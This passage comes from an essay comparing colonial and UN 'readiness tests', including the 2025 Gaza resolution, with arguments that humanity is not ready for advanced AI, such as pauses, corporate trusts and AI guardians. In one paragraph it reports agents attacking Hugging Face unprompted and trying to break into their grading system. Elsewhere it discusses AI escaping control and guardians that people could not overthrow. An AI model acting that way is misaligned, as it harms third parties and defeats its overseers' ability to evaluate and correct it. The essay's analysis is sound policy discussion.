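2. The Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, "satisfactorily" completes a reform programme and becomes able to take back control of Gaza "securely and effectively".
3. Once it has carried out the reforms and redevelopment has advanced, conditions "may finally be in place" for a credible pathway to self-determination and statehood.
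4. The United States sets up a dialogue between Israel and the Palestinians to agree on a political horizon.

The Board is to run the transition "until such time as" the second stage is complete, a phrase the League also used for the former Turkish territories in 1920. The resolution makes Palestinians' political future depend partly on a test of their government, though it does not call them immature. Much of it rests on other grounds, above all the need to stop a war and disarm Hamas. Passing the test would give Palestinians only the possibility of a pathway. The American delegate likewise spoke of a "possible pathway" once the Authority had made the necessary reforms, according to the United Nations' verbatim record, *The situation in the Middle East, including the Palestinian question* (2025).

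The resolution does not specify who decides when the reforms are satisfactory. It refers to "various proposals" for what the reforms should include, among them Trump's 2020 peace plan and a Saudi-French proposal. It does specify that the Israeli army, the stabilization force, the plan's guarantors and the United States are to agree on the terms of Israel's withdrawal, with standards and dates linked to disarmament. No Palestinian body is included, and Israeli troops may stay in a perimeter until Gaza is "properly secure" from any renewed threat.

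Authorization for the Board and the force ends on 31 December 2027 unless the Security Council renews it, and any permanent member can veto a renewal. In Bosnia, by contrast, the office continues until its supervisors agree to close it. But Palestinians would not automatically govern Gaza if the Board's authority expired. Israel could still hold much of the territory, and the Authority might have no means of entering it.

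Thirteen states voted for the resolution, and China and Russia abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza* (2025) summarizes their reasons. The American delegate said that a vote against the resolution was a vote to return to war. Algeria's delegate thought the resolution would help create the conditions for self-determination, and Greece's thought it opened a path to two states. Panama's delegate, like several others, thought an imperfect text was better than none. With winter coming and much of Gaza in ruins, this was a serious argument for a ceasefire and a relief operation. It was a weaker argument for a test of fitness for statehood, which the Council could have left out.

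Some of the sharpest criticism of the test came from states that voted for the resolution. Guyana's delegate wanted the Palestinian Authority to have an integral role in Gaza's recovery, without "preconditions that are not measurable". Pakistan's delegate called the right to self-determination "inherent and unconditional". Sierra Leone's delegate said that the Palestinian right to statehood did not depend on any reform programme, and that the Council could not suspend it or attach conditions to it. China complained that Palestine was "barely visible" in the text, and Russia said that the resolution could become a fig leaf for American and Israeli experiments. JCFA, an Israeli think tank, considered the framework a serious attempt to restructure Gaza's government and security, but found it legally and operationally ambiguous.

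A year later the first stage had barely begun. According to the Board's second report to the Council, as described by the Associated Press in ETV Bharat's *Board Of Peace Delivers Bleak Report On Gaza, Warning Of Ceasefire Collapse* (2026), Israel had still not let the technocratic committee start work in Gaza or taken the decisions needed to train and deploy a Palestinian police force. Hamas had accepted a roadmap in July for giving up its weapons and handing over government, as Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports, but had not disarmed. Local health authorities had counted 1,679 Palestinian deaths in Gaza since the ceasefire of October 2025, and about 1.36 million people were living in tents and makeshift shelters.

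On 29 November 2026 Israel approved the entry of the first foreign troops, solely to disarm Hamas. According to The Times of Israel's *Top Board of Peace envoy* (2026), the approval did not cover the police or the committee, and the Board cannot carry out its disarmament plan without them. Israel had also rejected a scheme, which Hamas accepted, to match disarmament in stages with Israeli withdrawals, and it will not withdraw until Hamas disarms. Hamas adds to the deadlock, since its leader responded to the Board's criticism by reaffirming the group's "project of jihad".

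JNS's *Board of Peace briefs Trump on latest Gaza developments, Kushner says* (2026) reports a claim by Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's envoy, that after a year no party can say that "compliance cannot be measured". He is probably right about weapons, air strikes and truckloads of aid, but it is harder to see how anyone would measure whether the Authority's reforms were satisfactory. Nearly half the authorized period has passed, and the committee that is supposed to run Gaza has had no chance to show whether it can. The future of ordinary people in Gaza depends on Hamas, the Authority and the Israeli cabinet, none of which they control.

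### Tests compared with dates

Iraq is the only territory that an outside body released after judging that it had passed a written test, and Britain, which administered Iraq, had named the year it would leave before the test existed. The administrators of Somaliland and East Timor left more or less on schedule, as the United States did in the Philippines. This is partly because governments that agree to a departure date have usually already decided to leave, so these cases do not show that a date would have had the same effect on an unwilling ruler.

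If nobody can agree on whether to end supervision, a readiness test keeps the ruler in place, as it has in Bosnia, while a fixed end date means he has to persuade others to let him stay. Neither method reliably produced good government afterwards, and these seven cases are too few and too different to show which is better at producing it.

| Territory | Who set the test | Who judged | Was there a date? | What happened |
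|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Permanent Mandates Commission, 1931 | League Council and Assembly, relying mostly on British information | Britain had proposed 1932 | Independent in 1932; Simele massacre in 1933 |
| Tanganyika | No precise test; the UN Charter set the goal | Britain, with UN missions advising | A mission proposed 20 to 25 years; Britain refused | Independent in 1961; one-party state from 1965 |
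| Somaliland under Italy | None | Nobody | Ten years | Independent on time in 1960; military coup in 1969 |
| Kosovo | UN administration, 2002–2003 | UN administration and leading governments | No | They began status talks with the standards unmet; declared independence in 2008 |
| Bosnia | Steering Board, 2008 | Steering Board | Dropped in 2008 | Office still open in late 2026 |
| East Timor | None; voters chose independence in 1999 | Nobody | Short transition, ending in May 2002 | Independent in 2002; foreign troops returned by invitation in 2006 |
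| Gaza | Security Council, 2025 | Nobody named for the Authority's reforms | The Board's authority ends on 31 December 2027 unless renewed | Committee not yet at work in late 2026 |

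## Claims that humanity is not yet wise enough to control advanced AI

Some philosophers, AI researchers and company heads now claim that humanity is not yet ready to control advanced AI, meaning AI systems able to match or exceed people, possibly by a wide margin, across most intellectual work. Their claim is similar to earlier ones about particular peoples, but it covers everybody. Others could rule the peoples that commissions and councils examined in the last century until they were ready, but if humanity as a whole is unready, there is no wiser people to take charge in the meantime.

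In *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about machines far more intelligent than people, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb", a line that The New Yorker repeats in its profile of him, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. In a passage that Chace quotes in a review of the book, Bostrom added that the sensible thing would be to put the bomb down gently, back out of the room and contact the nearest adult. But, he continued, there were many children, each with a trigger, and no adult in sight.

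People who share this worry have suggested three ways to manage until humanity is ready. Some would delay building the most powerful systems, others would let a small group hold the power on everyone's behalf, and a few have proposed building an AI to act as humanity's guardian.

### Unfit people and unsafe machines

People who want to hold back advanced AI may think that humanity lacks the wisdom or the institutions to use such power well. They may also think that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably do what people want, a problem that researchers call alignment. People often make both claims at once, but only the first is a judgment about people, like refusing someone a driving licence. The second is about the technology, and is more like closing a bridge because engineers have found cracks in it.

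If engineers solved alignment, someone worried only about the technology would lift the restriction on advanced AI. Anyone who would still keep it is worried, at least partly, about people, and only that worry resembles what colonial governments said about their subjects.

### Those who would wait

Bostrom wanted research on superintelligent machines to advance slowly. According to Reason's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of his book, he thought that people were "not ready now" for superintelligence and would not be for a long time. He complained of "the immaturity of our conduct". But he spent much of the book on the technical problem of controlling a machine more intelligent than its makers. A solution would remove much of his reason for delay, though he did not say who would certify it.

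In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that humanity's power to destroy itself had grown much faster than its wisdom. He wanted people first to reduce the risk of catastrophe to a low level, and then to take as long as they needed to work out what sort of future would be best, a stage he called the long reflection. In his view, people lack moral knowledge and would still lack it if every AI obeyed them perfectly. He thought they should be confident enough of their general aim before each irreversible step, but did not have to settle every question before acting.

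William MacAskill also defended the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), but he doubted that the world would ever hold a full long reflection. He suggested keeping options open and letting different societies try different ways of life, so that people could learn from the results. Neither philosopher named an outside judge, so the people doing the reflecting would decide for themselves whether they had reflected enough, although somebody would have to stop anyone who wanted to go ahead early.

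In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that governments should enforce the wait by law. They would ban companies from building any system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above that of the most capable people. Companies could still build what he calls tools, which may be very powerful but lack that combination. Governments would cap the computation that companies use to train and run AI. He thinks the cap is enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialized chips.

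Aguirre would allow stronger systems only after people have "the scientific understanding and governance capacity to do so safely", and he wants humanity as a whole to make that decision. He thinks solving alignment would not be enough, because a handful of giant companies could still use such systems to take power away from most people. He faults institutions more than anyone's character. He also expects AI tools to help people learn to govern powerful AI while they wait.

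Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In October 2025 it launched the Statement on Superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces the full text. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which they define as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They would lift the prohibition only when scientists broadly agree that developers will keep superintelligence safe and under control, and the public strongly supports developing it. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

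This is a fitness test with two conditions, and unlike most tests that colonial powers set, it does not measure the people it restrains. The first condition is about the technology. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". The second condition requires public consent, so it assumes the public is already competent to give or refuse it. The signatories gave no figure for how broad the consensus or how strong the support must be, and named no body to announce that either exists.

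### Amodei's essays of 2026

Dario Amodei is an unusual member of this group because he runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most powerful AI. On 26 January 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Fortune*), he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay about AI's dangers. The title comes from a scene in the film *Contact* in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they had survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. Amodei thought humanity was about to receive almost unimaginable power, and found it unclear whether "our social, political, and technological systems possess the maturity to wield it".

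Amodei was doubting systems rather than ordinary people. He praised the public for understanding that AI carries risks, and said he believed humanity had the strength to pass the test. But he did not want to wait for the systems to mature. He called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable", because other companies would build it nearly as fast, and authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones stopped. In June, he compared political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. This is a complaint about their speed, not necessarily their wisdom.

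By September Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gave three reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI to build the next generation of AI. He thought this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. They also tried to break into the system that was grading their work. The third reason concerned people rather than the machines. He wrote that society "must have a say" in how it uses AI and needs time to deliberate.

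Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He believed that an extra year or two of alignment research with current models could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, a pause is useful only once people have models powerful enough to learn from. This resembles Kant's point that people learn to use freedom by having it, though it is more cautious.

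He wanted outside experts, called embedded evaluators, to work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee and check whether it was using the time well. He admitted that Anthropic's own risk reports could not do this because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The evaluators were at work by November, but the blogger thezvi complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were not giving them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

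On 30 November he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but set out five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks of each new frontier model.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, test it.
3. Embedded evaluators work in every frontier company.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from building its own successors without people.
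5. Governments pace the most advanced work so that safety can keep up.

The speed limit would begin as a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen it. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a checkpoint system in which a model that reached a certain level of capability would need evidence of particular safety properties before it could go further. The wait would therefore end separately for each model, without anyone having to decide that humanity as a whole had become mature.

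Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Some people who agree with Amodei about the danger think this is far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI development to stop rather than slow down, had compared it to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50. After the new essay, Häggström (2026) corrected the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

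In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) tried to estimate how much time the measures would gain. His group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI development with a computer model. The estimates below are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months before AI can fully automate AI research |
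| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks before the same point |
| Training delay of six weeks | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |

Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China insisted on racing, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. They want to prevent the most dangerous systems from being built until people know "with high confidence" how to build them safely, which they think will take many years. This condition requires more technical knowledge but does not require people to become wiser.

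### A few people holding the power for everyone

Some AI companies have given special powers or duties to people who are supposed to look beyond profit. OpenAI declared in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary must act for another's benefit. In 2023 Anthropic announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and, under the original plan, would eventually choose a majority of its directors.

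These arrangements are closer to Burke's idea of power as a trust than to tutelage. Their designers wanted to guard against shareholders who might press a company to take risks for money, and did not claim that the public was immature, so they had no reason to set a test for the public to pass or a date for giving it control. The trustees and directors would judge whether the company was serving humanity, and the arrangement could last as long as the company did.

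Companies also decide who may use their strongest models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it is better at flagging misuse. Anthropic judges its own progress toward that goal. It says it lacks a technical ability, which matters because of a very small number of users. Amodei argued in January that most people who want to kill on a large scale have lacked the skill to do it, and that AI could supply that skill.

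Suppose that 200 million people use a model and 20 of them, or one in ten million, want to use it to commit mass murder. Keeping the model from everyone because of those 20 may or may not be right, but it does not imply that the rest are immature, just as a pharmacist can lock up the morphine without thinking that most of her customers are immature.

It also matters whether the restriction binds the people who impose it. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies to its own researchers, though it exempts safety work, and worry about the technology would justify such a rule. A company that withholds a model from the public but keeps using it freely needs a reason to think its staff are safer users than other people. It may have one, since it can watch a few thousand employees more closely than millions of strangers. But it can't consistently say that all of humanity is too immature for the model, because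 that includes its staff.

In *Superintelligence*, an essay with the same title as the book it discusses, Goertzel (2015) reports that Bostrom thought advanced AI development might have to be restricted to a small set of government-approved researchers. The approval would be a fitness test for individuals, rather like a surgeon's licence.

Amodei's January essay applies a version of the argument to countries. He wanted democracies to deny authoritarian governments the chips and chip-making equipment they need for powerful AI, which would hold those governments back "for a few years" and give democracies time to build more carefully. Of the 2026 proposals, this looks most like the old standard of civilization, because one group of states would decide which others may have the technology. But Amodei objects to how those governments might use AI against their own people and other countries,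 and does not argue that the Chinese people are too backward to govern themselves.

### An AI as guardian

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed a way to supply Bostrom's missing adult two years before Bostrom's book appeared. In a 2012 paper he asked whether humanity should build a global "AI Nanny" to delay the arrival of much more powerful machines until people understood them better. The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, control a great many robots, and have access to worldwide surveillance. Its designers would task it with ending disease and scarcity and preventing anyone from developing technologies that threatened its work. They would also build in strong inhibitions against changing its own goals or doing anything that most people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. Goertzel thought the idea was worth studying but did not claim to be sure of it.

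The Nanny would have to give up control of the world within 200 years, but to a more intelligent AI rather than to the people it had looked after. Italy, by contrast, ran Somaliland for ten years and then had to hand it over to Somalis.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work full time on the dangers of superintelligence, suggested in 2004 that an AI should act on what he called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. To show how a request can differ from a wish, he described a man named Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and cares what Fred wants will give him box B.

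Under this scheme, the AI could act on people's wiser wishes before they became wise. It would predict the result of their education without their having to go through it, and it would also judge what they would have learned. Yudkowsky meant this partly to protect the public. He wanted humanity to remain in charge of its future, and he did not want the programmers of the first superintelligent machine to impose their values on everybody else. The AI could even replace itself with some other arrangement if people would have chosen that after enough thought. According to Reason, Bostrom suggested a similar but simpler approach: tell the machine to do what people would have asked of it after long and hard thought.

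Unlike Russell or Lifland, anyone who proposes an AI guardian has to assume that engineers can make it safe, since an unsafe one could not look after anybody. The remaining reason for putting it in charge is that people know too little or choose badly. These proposals therefore come closest to saying that humanity is unfit, and their proponents have been careful about when to use them. Bostrom wanted slow research first. Yudkowsky now campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development, and he and Nate Soares argued for one in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

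### Those who want wide access or a public decision now

OpenAI's founders started in 2015 from nearly the opposite idea. They wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", so that its power would be less dangerous. Anyone who still holds this view will think a trust or a restricted release adds to the danger by concentrating power.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, also objected to Amodei's November essay because it has pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down, according to Freedom Bunker. He thinks established companies, which can afford many lawyers, would end up writing the rules. Le Pogam has a business interest in light regulation, as Amodei has in rules that his company can easily meet. Le Pogam can hold this view without believing that people are wise, as long as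 he believes officials are no wiser.

Others deny that the technology is especially dangerous. Amodei describes the belief that AI models will do what people train them to do, so worrying that they will rebel is like worrying that a robot vacuum cleaner will. He understands this to be the position of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field. If it is correct, only doubts about the people using AI could justify restricting it.

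Governments have had their own reasons for refusing to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of governing AI. Trump's objection was about winning a race and the newspaper's was about an American company's right to set the pace, so neither depends on whether humanity is mature.

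Some US politicians want voters' representatives to decide now. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause other advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. The permanent ban does not rest on a claim that people are not yet ready, because its sponsors do not expect them to become ready for the technology. The pause would end when Congress finished its work, regardless of anyone's judgement of the public.

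Amodei also wants Congress to legislate and would let states pass stronger laws. Charlie Bullock, who directs policy at the research organization LawAI, liked the essay but does not expect Anthropic to follow it. He said the only federal bill the company had supported would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

Letting the public decide about AI can conflict with giving people wide access to it, because the public may choose to restrict it. In an American poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement, 64 per cent of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the unregulated development then under way. The institute was campaigning for a ban when it published these figures, so another pollster might get different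 ones. Voters who passed such a ban would still be governing themselves, even if they passed it because they thought they were not ready for the technology.

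## How the AI claims stand up to the objections

Voters who ban superintelligence are restraining themselves, which differs from colonial rule, where other people restrained the Filipinos and the Congolese. Some other proposals about advanced AI are closer to colonial rule. How close depends on which of the five premises they require and whether anyone would end up ruling anyone else.

### When nobody is ready

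Colonial governments used their own countries as the standard for judging their subjects. That was unfair in many ways, but countries with working parliaments did exist for people to study. No society has yet controlled a machine much more intelligent than its makers, so nobody knows how much wisdom that takes. The claim that alignment is unsolved is specific enough to test. The claim that humanity is too immature is about as vague as the requirement for "a stable government" was in the Philippines, and anyone who relies on it can keep adding requirements in the same way.

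A Belgian official who thought the Congolese unready could point out that he had run a ministry and they had not. Someone who thinks all of humanity is unready for advanced AI cannot claim such an advantage. If the incapacity premise is true of everyone, no human candidate can satisfy the entitlement premise.

He can make the weaker claim that some people are less unready than others. That is probably true, since some laboratories must be more careful than others. But that claim compares particular people, so he needs evidence about them. He still has to answer Estlund's question of why knowing best, or in this case being careful, makes anyone boss.

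A general pause avoids this problem by restraining everyone equally. It puts nobody in charge of another people's schools, taxes or courts. But somebody has to enforce it. Under Aguirre's cap on computation, the governments with authority over the few chip makers would do much of the enforcing, and they might exempt their own armies. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. Five that already had them promised to negotiate towards disarmament but set no date, and all five still have them. A pause on AI that exempted its enforcers would look much like tutelage to everyone else.

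The risk also falls on different people. When Kasavubu accepted the possibility of bloodshed after independence, he could at least argue that the Congolese were taking the risk themselves. A company that builds an AI it cannot control endangers people in every country, almost none of whom agreed to it. Mill's harm principle allows a government to stop even fully competent adults from harming others, so it can stop the company without calling anyone immature, just as it can stop a factory from poisoning a river.

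Protection from harm is a better justification than paternalism, but it allows a government to restrict little beyond the dangerous work. If engineers had already made advanced AI safe, Ord would still want people to reflect for a long time before taking irreversible steps with it. He could say this would protect future generations, who are also third parties. But people can defend almost any restriction on the living that way, so the danger to those generations has to be specific. Western powers abused this kind of justification when they kept their own courts in China and Japan and said they were protecting their citizens there.

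### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Kant and Macaulay expected newly free people to govern themselves badly at first and then improve, which requires a chance to try again. Soldiers ended Uganda's elected government, and many Ugandans suffered for it, but the country survived. If an AI permanently escaped human control, or somebody used one to seize power permanently, people might have no chance to learn from what happened.

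This objection to learning by practice applies only to mistakes of that size. People can recover from most AI failures and study them. The attack on Hugging Face was serious, but it helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down.

Whether a judge should allow a step depends heavily on how harmful the worst mistake would be. If allowing a dangerous step would do harm *a* and holding back a safe one would do harm *b*, the judge should allow the step only if the probability that it is safe is above *a*/(*a* + *b*).

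| Size of *a* compared with *b* | Probability of safety that the judge needs |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.5 |
| 10 times | 0.91 |
| 100 times | 0.99 |
| 1,000 times | 0.999 |

If *a* is a thousand times *b*, even a judge with nothing to gain must be more than 99.9 per cent sure before agreeing, and should refuse at 99 per cent. A very high bar therefore does not prove bad faith, though in the Congo it would have been good reason for suspicion.

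But whoever estimates *a* can choose a value that decides the answer, whatever the evidence shows. Weeks came close to doing this when he wrote that the life of the Filipino people might be at stake. If someone treats extinction as infinitely bad, no probability short of certainty is enough to end the wait. A company could exaggerate *a* to keep out its rivals, or a government could do so to keep a technology for itself. People in a hurry can cheat too, by playing down the danger or by blaming delay for the death of every patient waiting for a cure that AI might have found, though delay may well cause some of those deaths. Nobody has measured either the danger or the harm from delay, and many of the people who know most about the dangers work for companies with a stake in the answer.

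The case for waiting depends on what each year of delay achieves. Suppose a catastrophe would do a thousand times as much harm as one year's needless delay. A year's wait is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. If safety research during the year cuts that chance from 3 per cent to 2 per cent, the benefit is about ten times the harm of the delay. If nobody does anything useful with the year, waiting brings no benefit, however great the danger is. People will still argue about the percentages, but outsiders can check whether researchers did the work they promised.

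### Who gains while others wait

The comparison with colonial rule is closest when a company or a state decides when others are ready and gains from the delay. A company that withholds a model from the public usually loses sales, which gives it a reason to end the wait. But if it uses the model to build a better one before its competitors can, or sells access to a few rich customers, it may gain by waiting. In that case *b* in the rule is negative, as it was for a ruler who gained by staying.

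States could be in the same position. Amodei's suggestion that democracies hold back authoritarian governments "for a few years" is a forecast, like Van Bilsen's thirty years for the Congo, and the states that have the chips could keep extending it. Neither the long reflection nor the Statement on Superintelligence names an outside judge. Unlike Belgium, most of the statement's signatories would gain little from delay, but whoever enforced the prohibition might gain a great deal.

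Colonial rulers left partly because staying had become too much trouble. In the Congo, for example, people boycotted the courts and markets. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument, that modern economies and states serve people fairly well because they cannot run without human work. Pay for labour has stayed at about 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century. If AI did most of that work, strikes would lose their force, and a state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to let its citizens choose the government. Nobody would have to plan this, because firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that did not. The researchers think people's loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible".

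This argument about incentives is untested, since no state has yet been able to do without its people. If it is right, a small group holding advanced AI on humanity's behalf could be harder to remove than any colonial government was, and people would have less reason to trust its promise to hand over power.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills that they think AI will soon replace. An official who expected the Congo to stay Belgian until 1985 had a similar reason not to hurry to train officers. The skills at risk include those needed to check the machines. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), institutions are already beginning to delegate judgement to systems whose reasoning they cannot fully examine. If a society loses the people who can ask what a system optimized and which evidence it left out, it becomes less able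 to inspect the system. People under an AI guardian might therefore become steadily less able to replace it, much as Mill feared that people under a good despot would lose the ability to think about public affairs.

### Whether a friendly AI would still be a master

An AI guardian would at least not share humanity's unreadiness. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that AI could become more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. He would eventually let it make most high-stakes decisions. This is guardianship rather than tutelage, because he does not expect people to take back power once they mature.

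Bentham's Bulldog proposes a fitness test for the AI. Before giving it power, he thinks people should have strong evidence that it has no hidden schemes, reasons well about ethics, and has stable preferences that are still open to good arguments. It should also have done well at less important jobs, such as running a company. This is an improvement on colonial rule, under which the rulers judged whether the ruled were fit. But his confidence that today's models are already nicer than people rests largely on what the models say, which is weak evidence of how they would use power.

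Passing every part of this test would not satisfy the philosopher Robert Sparrow. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers took control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, answers that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He relies on Pettit's idea of domination, according to which people under such an AI are unfree even if it never interferes with them.

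Sparrow considers the reply that an AI might only carry out what people decided, as a civil service does for a parliament. He agrees that AI can be a useful tool in this way, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government must justify itself to its citizens, and if they reject its reasons, they must be able to check it and in the last resort overthrow it. People who worry about superintelligence assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power, so citizens could not overthrow it.

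In his view, designers would have to make an AI incapable of acting against people's interests, because one that never wanted to harm anyone would still be able to. He doubts anyone could do this to a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake it had made about what people's interests are. People who understood their position would try to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners, and would have trouble making plans without worrying about how it would respond.

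Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. He suspects that writers on friendly AI have overlooked domination partly because rich technology companies and their founders fund much of their work. This funding might explain an oversight, but it does not show that the writers are wrong.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this has to be bad. He points out that Sparrow's reasons apply equally to God, whom nobody could overthrow either, and that many people want God to exist. He also imagines a decadent future humanity about to attack every alien civilization that might become a rival, and argues that an AI that could stop the attack would be better than one that could not. Luck thinks people should want as much freedom as they can have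 while something remains able to interfere for the right reasons, as parents can with their children.

The alien example is persuasive, but it is about protecting others from harm. It would justify stopping even mature adults, and it gives the AI no right to govern people who threaten nobody. Luck could extend the comparison with children to claim that humans are not mature enough to govern themselves. He notes this in a footnote but says he is not making that argument.

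According to *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), no reward can adequately compensate for losing autonomy. It notes that people once opposed freeing slaves by arguing that a slave could be happy. That is a good reason to distrust reports of contented subjects, as the Belgian public might have done in the 1950s. But "no reward" seems too strong if the alternative is extinction, and Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets.

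### A guardian with limited powers

Rost tests a much more limited guardian than Goertzel's Nanny. His imagined AI far exceeds every human institution in ability but has a single task, such as watching for threats to human survival. National and local governments keep all their other powers. People can suspend or end the AI's role, and it lapses unless they periodically renew it. Rost assumes the AI is at least trying to do its job. He then applies six conditions, drawn from political theory and research on AI safety.

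| Condition | What it requires | Result for the imagined AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible right to decide, with reasons that citizens can assess | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Accountability | It must explain itself and face consequences | Fails for now; technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Unsolved; technical progress might help |
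| Non-domination | People can contest and control what it does | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Society can cope if it breaks down | Structural failure that better design might fix |

A structural failure is one that would remain no matter how engineers built such a system. Several AIs that checked one another might reduce the danger of relying on a single machine, and independent courts might enforce the limits of its task. But Rost does not think better institutions could fix the other two structural failures, because they come from the gap in ability itself.

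The checks on a superintelligence would also tend to fail together, because they all depend on people being able to judge its work. With a central bank, one check can work when another fails. If the bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its governor, see whether prices are stable and appoint somebody else.

One might object that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail a test taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the test, and that central banks largely meet its standard for accountability. This is a fair answer for the test as a whole, but the failure on legitimacy follows almost directly from his assumption that people could not understand the AI's reasoning even with full access to it. He grants that if better tools could make the reasoning understandable, this failure would become a technical problem.

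Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, ask why AI that summarizes what a public wants should not simply replace voting. They hold that legitimate authority depends on conditional authorization among people who are roughly equals. Voters can give an official power and take it away because they trust themselves to notice when he is wrong. In their view, nobody would feel qualified to resist a judgement "deemed superintelligent", even if the machine were not, so the authorization would become unconditional. Revel and Pénigaud would let such systems advise the public but not make binding decisions.

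A user can take advice without giving up her own judgement. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks the user should weigh an AI's answer together with her other evidence rather than let it replace her own reasons. For example, a doctor who reads a scan before looking at the machine's result stays in practice and may notice when the result is strange. Lange admits that this is demanding. It also becomes less useful as the machine improves, because a doctor who is nearly always wrong when she disagrees with it should give her own reading very little weight.

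### Consent, narrow scope and revocability

A defender of an AI guardian could propose putting it to a vote. Bentham's Bulldog compares handing over decisions to AI with electing representatives. But voters can replace a representative at the next election with somebody of similar ability. A worldwide vote would also leave the losing minority under a ruler it had rejected, and would commit people not yet born. Kant's objection to contracts for permanent guardianship applies too. Consent would answer most of the objections only if people remained free to refuse.

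The same essay suggests giving political rights to digital minds, AI systems whose welfare matters for its own sake. There could be so many of them that they would eventually make nearly all decisions. The people they outvoted might feel as if a colonial power had brought in settlers to win a referendum. Excluding digital minds would also be unjust if they have interests, but there is no accepted way yet to tell whether they do.

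Narrowing the guardian's task answers part of the objection, since people would still run most of their own affairs. Rost describes three ways in which the task could grow:

- Legislatures see how well the AI does its first job and vote to give it more.
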